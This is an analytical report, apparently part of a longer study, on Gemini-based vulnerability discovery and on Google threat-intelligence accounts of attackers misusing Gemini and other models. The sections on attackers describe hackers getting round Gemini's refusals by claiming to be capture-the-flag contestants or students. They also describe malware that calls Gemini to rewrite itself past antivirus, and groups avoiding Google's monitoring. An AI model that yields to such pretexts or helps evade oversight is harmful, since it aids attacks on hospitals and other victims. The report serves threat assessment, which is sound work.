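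A patch is harder to check than a crash because tests must show both that the flaw is gone and that everything else still works. For example, a patch could stop a program from crashing on a malformed image by making it reject a large share of valid images too. Most projects have tests for only part of what their software does. When maintainers accept a patch, they confirm that it is good enough to include, but not necessarily that the old code was dangerous.

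CodeMender has since become part of a commercial product from Google Cloud, which combines it with tools from Wiz to confirm which flaws pose a real risk and to produce fixes.

### The flaw in hospital software

Google's best-known example of a flaw found by Gemini 4 Argon came from Wiz's Scan for Good program, which looks for security holes in public services, important infrastructure and charities. According to Zorz, Google says Argon found a critical vulnerability in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it.

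Google did not name the software or say whether its maker had repaired it. Bruce (2026), in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, also notes that Google did not name the vendor. The secrecy is understandable if hospitals were still at risk, but it prevents outsiders from checking the finding. Google also did not say how many times the earlier models had tried, so "missed" could mean that a model failed once or 100 times.

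According to *Scan for Good* (Luttwak and Nagli, 2026), the program generally starts with AI systems looking for weaknesses in websites and other services that anyone can reach over the internet. Researchers at Wiz then test each finding just far enough to confirm that it is real, and tell the affected organization privately. If Wiz handled the Argon flaw this way, its researchers confirmed it. That confirmation would not be quite independent, because Wiz is now a Google subsidiary (Geller, 2026, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities*).

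The program's other cases are examples of what such scans find. At one public hospital, anyone online could have taken control of an alert channel that reached phones across the hospital. At a private hospital, a flaw in the appointment page gave control of a server holding patients' clinical information. A national archive had left an administrator's key on a public server, which would have let a stranger change or delete 8.8 million files. Luttwak and Nagli do not say that either hospital case is the flaw attributed to Argon.

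By September 2026, the program had led to the repair of hundreds of exposures, and Wiz's main AI testing agent had found thousands of serious ones in total. These numbers aren't comparable with Big Sleep's first 20, because a flaw in SQLite can affect every program that contains it, while a misplaced key usually affects one organization. But misplaced keys and missing access checks don't cause crashes, so Big Sleep's method doesn't cover them. Attackers also need far less skill to use them.

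### The maintainers' complaint

Volunteers do much of the work on the software that Big Sleep examines, and even a correct report takes them time to handle. In June 2025, Nick Wellnhofer, the unpaid maintainer of the widely used library libxml2, announced that he would stop giving security reports special treatment, because they were taking up several hours of his week. He was complaining about security reports in general, but AI can greatly increase their number.

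That autumn, FFmpeg's developers publicly criticized Google over a Big Sleep report of a flaw in code for playing a video format from a 1990s LucasArts game. They fixed the flaw but objected that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find obscure flaws and leaving volunteers to repair them. They wanted Google to send patches or money with its reports.

The age of the format is a weaker objection than it sounds, because software like FFmpeg often detects a file's format automatically. An attacker could therefore send such a file to someone who has never heard of the game. The complaint about labor is much stronger, particularly because of the deadlines. Project Zero gives a project 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the project fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If a project's volunteers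 have 10 hours a week for security and each repair takes five, they can make about 25 repairs in 90 days. If an AI system sends them 40 valid reports at once, they will miss the deadline for about 15.

In July 2025, Google also began a trial, covering Big Sleep, in which it announces that it has reported a flaw to a particular project within a week of doing so. It argued that companies that use the project's code in their products need early warning to prepare to install the fix. The notice contains no technical details that would help an attacker. Google accepted that the notice might bring some projects unwelcome attention, but thought that the benefit of a simple rule for everyone outweighed this drawback.

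That reply addresses the danger to users better than it addresses the burden on volunteers. CodeMender's patches address that burden more directly because they do much of the repair work, though maintainers must still review them. Big Sleep at least reports real flaws, while some people use AI to submit reports of imaginary ones. In January 2026, the data-transfer project curl ended its cash rewards for bug reports because it was receiving so many bad submissions.

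### From a flaw to an attack

An attacker with a crash still has to turn it into a reliable exploit and carry out the rest of the attack chain. Project Zero did not need to do either to get the first SQLite flaw fixed. DeepMind's cost model implies that even if discovering vulnerabilities were free, most of an attack's cost would remain.

The comparison with attackers is also imperfect because Google could pay for a lot of computing. Google could also read the source code, but so can attackers when it is public, as it is for SQLite and FFmpeg. Having the source code is an advantage only with closed products, and the Wiz cases show that AI can find serious weaknesses in live systems without it.

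The budget matters more, but Google did not say how many runs failed before Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw. Even a very low success rate could be affordable. At the $12.50 per attempt estimated earlier for Argon, a search that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would cost about $12,500 per flaw, probably less than months of an expert's time. An attacker would also have to get those requests past Google's safeguards or use another model.

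An attacker also doesn't always need an unknown flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, point out that much real-world harm comes from flaws that the software's maker has fixed but many users have not yet patched. An attacker can compare the code before and after the fix to see what was wrong. Big Sleep did something similar with SQLite, where it also started from a recent change. Other products that contain the same code can remain vulnerable for a long time. In October 2026, more than 15 months after SQLite's developers fixed CVE-2025-6965, Siemens was still updating its list of affected industrial products.

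AI is also making it faster to turn security patches into exploits. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports a case from November 2026 in which, according to Google, no human took part. Big Sleep's early results left people to turn a flaw into a working exploit, but that step no longer always requires them. Finding many flaws with AI may therefore create some danger even when every finder is honest, because attackers can use each published fix to learn where to look in unpatched machines.

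Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the flaws AI finds are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. This may reflect which flaws researchers use AI to find. Projects like Big Sleep look for memory errors, many of which can lead to remote code execution, so the difference does not show that AI is inherently better at finding dangerous flaws.

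Big Sleep's discovery of the first SQLite flaw makes Gemini's poor early test scores less reassuring. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved none of the 13 Hack The Box challenges and did little better than guessing on several multiple-choice tests of vulnerable code. But those multiple-choice tests did not let it run the code, whereas Big Sleep did. Big Sleep also needed only one success among many possible starting points. A model can therefore fail nearly every challenge that a tester sets and still find something valuable when specialists choose the target, build the tools and let it keep trying.

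## How attackers have used Gemini

Big Sleep's results show what Google's own specialists can do with a model, but Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns how much a model helps attackers. Google can observe some of this directly because hackers use Gemini, and Google can link some of their accounts to groups it already tracks. Its Threat Intelligence Group described what it saw in six reports, published in January and November 2025 and in February, May, September and November 2026. In the first three, hackers mostly used Gemini to do familiar work faster. The later reports are more alarming, but their most serious cases involve other models or models that Google did not name.

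### What government hackers asked for

The first report, Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), covers prompts that government-backed groups typed into the Gemini web app. Analysts reviewed the prompts with help from a language model. A spokesperson said the research took place during 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. So the hackers were mostly using the generations of Gemini that solved none of the Hack The Box challenges.

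Google counted more than 20 Chinese groups, more than 10 Iranian groups, nine North Korean groups and three Russian groups using Gemini. The Iranian groups used it most, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of Iranian use. Google sorted the groups' requests by the seven attack stages that DeepMind used in its tests. Those tests drew on a catalog of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

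| Stage | Typical requests to Gemini |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Background on armies, defense companies and their staff |
| Weaponization | Rewriting published malware in another programming language |
| Delivery | Text for phishing emails, adapted to the target |
| Exploitation | Explanations of publicly known vulnerabilities |
| Installation | Help with installing software across a network |
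| Command and control | Commands for managing machines remotely |
| Actions on objectives | Scripts for extracting emails and moving large files |

Many of these requests could have come from an ordinary computer administrator, a comparison Google made for the Chinese groups. Some had nothing to do with hacking. For example, North Korean users asked for cover letters and asked about typical salaries, probably to help their country's IT workers get jobs at Western companies under false names. Capture-the-flag challenges don't test for the skill this scheme needs, though it has affected hundreds of American companies.

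Gemini usually refused hackers' openly malicious requests. A few hackers pasted in jailbreak prompts they had found online, but these failed. One group gave up after a single refusal.

Google concluded that the hackers had become more productive but had not developed new abilities. It compared Gemini to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two ready-made toolkits that help skilled attackers work faster. It added that less skilled attackers could also use AI to learn and build tools more quickly. Attackers have done a great deal of damage with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, so the comparison offers limited reassurance.

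### Three documented cases

By the second report, some hackers had found better ways around the refusals. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a China-linked hacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already broken into. When Gemini declined, the hacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The hacker then reused the story for other requests, including help with phishing. This lie is hard to catch because real contestants ask the same questions.

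In the second case, members of an Iranian group that Google calls Temp.Zagros posed as students working on a university project or paper. The group had previously relied on public tools and was now writing its own malware, which Google described as "an evolution in the group's capability". This is one of the closest examples in the record to an attacker gaining a new ability with Gemini's help, though the group might have started writing its own malware without it. The group also gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the campaign.

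The third case has the clearest link between a conversation with Gemini and a real attack. The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which covers the last quarter of 2025, describes a group of unknown origin that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account details. Shortly afterwards, the group sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. Gemini evidently contributed to the reconnaissance, but the group might have quickly found the same addresses with a search engine.

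Other groups relied on Gemini for routine work. A Chinese group, UNC795, used it several days a week to fix code and do research, even though Gemini refused the group's requests for prohibited material. Presumably the permitted answers were useful enough for the group to keep using it. Another suspected Chinese hacker used Gemini to work with unfamiliar cloud systems. Google classed this as a productivity gain, but helping someone attack a kind of system they do not understand also reduces the skill they need, which is part of uplift.

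### Malware that calls Gemini

Attackers have also written malware that queries an AI model while running. The November 2025 report describes PROMPTFLUX, which uses Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software will not recognize it. The program was unfinished and could not break into a network. The Russian government-backed group APT28 was already using another program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands for collecting documents. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

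Two later programs also used Gemini. HONESTCUE, described in the February report, requests a short piece of code from Gemini for the next part of the attack. Google pointed out that the request looks harmless to anyone who cannot see the rest of the malware, which makes it hard for a filter to catch. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap.

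These programs don't require a model with much hacking skill. PROMPTFLUX used a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash and PROMPTSPY used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both small, cheap models. Google can cut off such malware by disabling the accounts it uses, although the operators of PROMPTSPY could supply new access keys without reinstalling the program.

Criminals also resell Gemini under other names. The makers of Xanthorox advertised it as a custom, privately hosted AI for writing malware, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google shut down the accounts involved. The case suggests that some criminals could not build a good enough model of their own.

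### The most serious attacks used other models

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

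Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, but it had "high confidence" that they had used some AI model to help find and exploit the flaw, because the code had tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then had a model write the script.

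The September report describes an attacker who broke into an organization's cloud systems and used AI agents to scan for weaknesses and collect login details. CyberInsider reports that the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours and stole thousands of credentials belonging to other organizations. The agents fixed errors as they went, without continuous human direction. Google's researchers thought the speed and independence were new, but not the techniques. The account refers only to "an AI coding chatbot", so it isn't evidence about Gemini.

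Two months later, attackers used a system that turned security patches into exploits. Google believes AI carried out this attack from start to finish. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system combined leading commercial models with models running on the attackers' own machines, but does not name any of the models. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

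"Fully automated" needs some qualification, because a file in the system told its user where to enter access keys, so a person at least set it up. Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, according to *Google*, an article for The Hill (Mancini, 2026). The system also looked for flaws that software makers had already patched. The November case therefore does not contradict Google's statement in September that it had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous system for finding and exploiting zero-days against real targets.

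Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026. If such flaws turned up independently at 11 a month, about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more. Something probably changed, but the count does not show that AI, let alone Gemini, caused the increase. More activity also doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks. Otto reports that after the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

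### How Google's judgment changed

| Report | Main evidence | Google's overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Known groups' prompts in the Gemini web app | Higher productivity, no new abilities |
| November 2025 | Gemini activity, malware and criminal forums | New kinds of AI malware in use, but Gemini still mainly a productivity tool |
| February 2026 | Gemini activity, malware and disrupted campaigns | No breakthroughs by government or propaganda groups |
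| May 2026 | Gemini activity, Mandiant's investigations and Google's own research | A shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use |
| September 2026 | Mandiant's investigations, tracking of attackers and detections on Google's platforms | Agents coordinate existing tools with much less human help |
| November 2026 | Findings from Google's threat analysts and Mandiant | First attack run from start to finish by AI |

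The evidence changed along with the judgment. The January 2025 report was about Gemini, but by May 2026 Google was drawing on break-ins that Mandiant had investigated, regardless of which model the attackers had used. The table therefore shows how AI-assisted attacks developed, but it doesn't show that Gemini became more dangerous.

Gemini still plays a larger part in the May report than in earlier ones. The Chinese group APT27 used it to speed up work on software probably meant to manage a network that hides where attacks come from. Another group had Gemini act as a security expert while it looked for flaws in routers and other devices. Google also saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits, on a scale Google thought would be impractical without AI. Google did not name the model that APT45 used.

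By September, John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, was willing to assume that every attacker used AI and had benefited from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity*. In November, Mancini quoted him as saying that the latest attacks exploited unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale but did not rely on "groundbreaking methods".

Google's distinction between productivity and new abilities doesn't fit its framework well, because Cyber Uplift Level 1 is about added harm, and attackers can do more harm without gaining new abilities. In the earlier hypothetical example, ten attempts a year caused $100 million of expected harm. If AI lets the criminals make 30 attempts a year with no improvement in skill, expected harm rises to $300 million. Google's threat analysts could accurately call that a productivity gain, but the added harm might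 still be severe.

Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, describes criminals and governments using AI to automate and expand their attacks. If small groups can reach as many victims as a government can, that comes close to what the critical level describes. But the damage also depends on whether they can break into well-defended targets, which is a separate ability.

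### What Google cannot see

Google can read prompts sent to Gemini, but not those sent to a rival's model or to one running on the attacker's own computer. In the January 2025 report, Google suggested that Russian groups might be avoiding Gemini to escape monitoring, or might be using Russian or other Western models. APT28 used Qwen a few months later, which shows that a group's use of Gemini can understate its overall use of AI.

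Google also has to recognize attackers before it can report them, so the record probably overrepresents careless ones. Temp.Zagros revealed the address of its server. Google discovered another group's AI system, which managed more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys, on a server the group had left exposed. More careful groups are harder to spot. In the May report, Google described Chinese groups using software that creates accounts automatically or combines many accounts on different AI services. SecurityBrief reports that one intruder switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account, where the requests could easily pass for a legitimate customer's.

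Refusals and bans further distort the record. When Gemini refuses a request, Google learns what the attacker wanted but not whether the model could have provided it. Google may also lose track of attackers after closing their accounts. Google describes the critical level for a model without safeguards, but these reports mostly cover a model with them. Few reports of serious misuse could mean that Gemini has little to offer attackers, or that its safeguards work well.

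Google often doesn't know what happened after a conversation with Gemini. In February 2026, it said it had begun to understand better how the use of Gemini led to real operations. It had found no public copies of the propaganda articles that users asked Gemini to write.

Nobody outside Google can check how it chose these cases. Google has a reason to play down misuse because it sells Gemini, but it also benefits when AI attacks look serious because it sells protection against them. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes a Gemini-based defense product alongside the November findings. Google's statement that the criminals in the May case had probably not used Gemini is plausible, since it can search its own records, but outsiders can't verify it.

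### What would show uplift

The most serious gap in the reports is that none compares the time or money an attack took with AI to what a similar attack took without it. Comparing groups that use Gemini with groups that don't would not be enough, because the more ambitious groups may be the ones that try new tools.

A better comparison would follow the same attackers over time. Suppose investigators recovered the full records of an attack that shut down a hospital network, and found that the group had failed for two years to get past one stage, then succeeded within a week of getting a model's help with it. If the group had hired nobody new and bought no new tools, that would be strong evidence of uplift. To meet the threshold, the attack would also have to do severe damage, either alone or combined with many others.

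Google could use its own account bans to estimate how much Gemini helps attackers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it banned 40 groups that had each averaged two confirmed break-ins a month. If the average then fell to 1.5, while similar groups that had never used Gemini continued as before, Gemini might have accounted for about a quarter of the banned groups' break-ins. Google would have to exclude cases like Temp.Zagros, where it also disrupted the attackers' servers. The estimate would also be too low for the framework's purposes, because the framework compares the harm with a world without generative AI, and banned groups can switch to another model.

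The six-hour credential theft would be a good first case to study because investigators know roughly what the attacker did and how long it took. Security experts could estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, as DeepMind's ten experts did for thirteen older attacks, and Mandiant could trace how criminals used the stolen credentials and what the victims lost. That would give the time saved and the damage done for at least one real attack, but the result would apply to Gemini only if the attacker's chatbot was Gemini.
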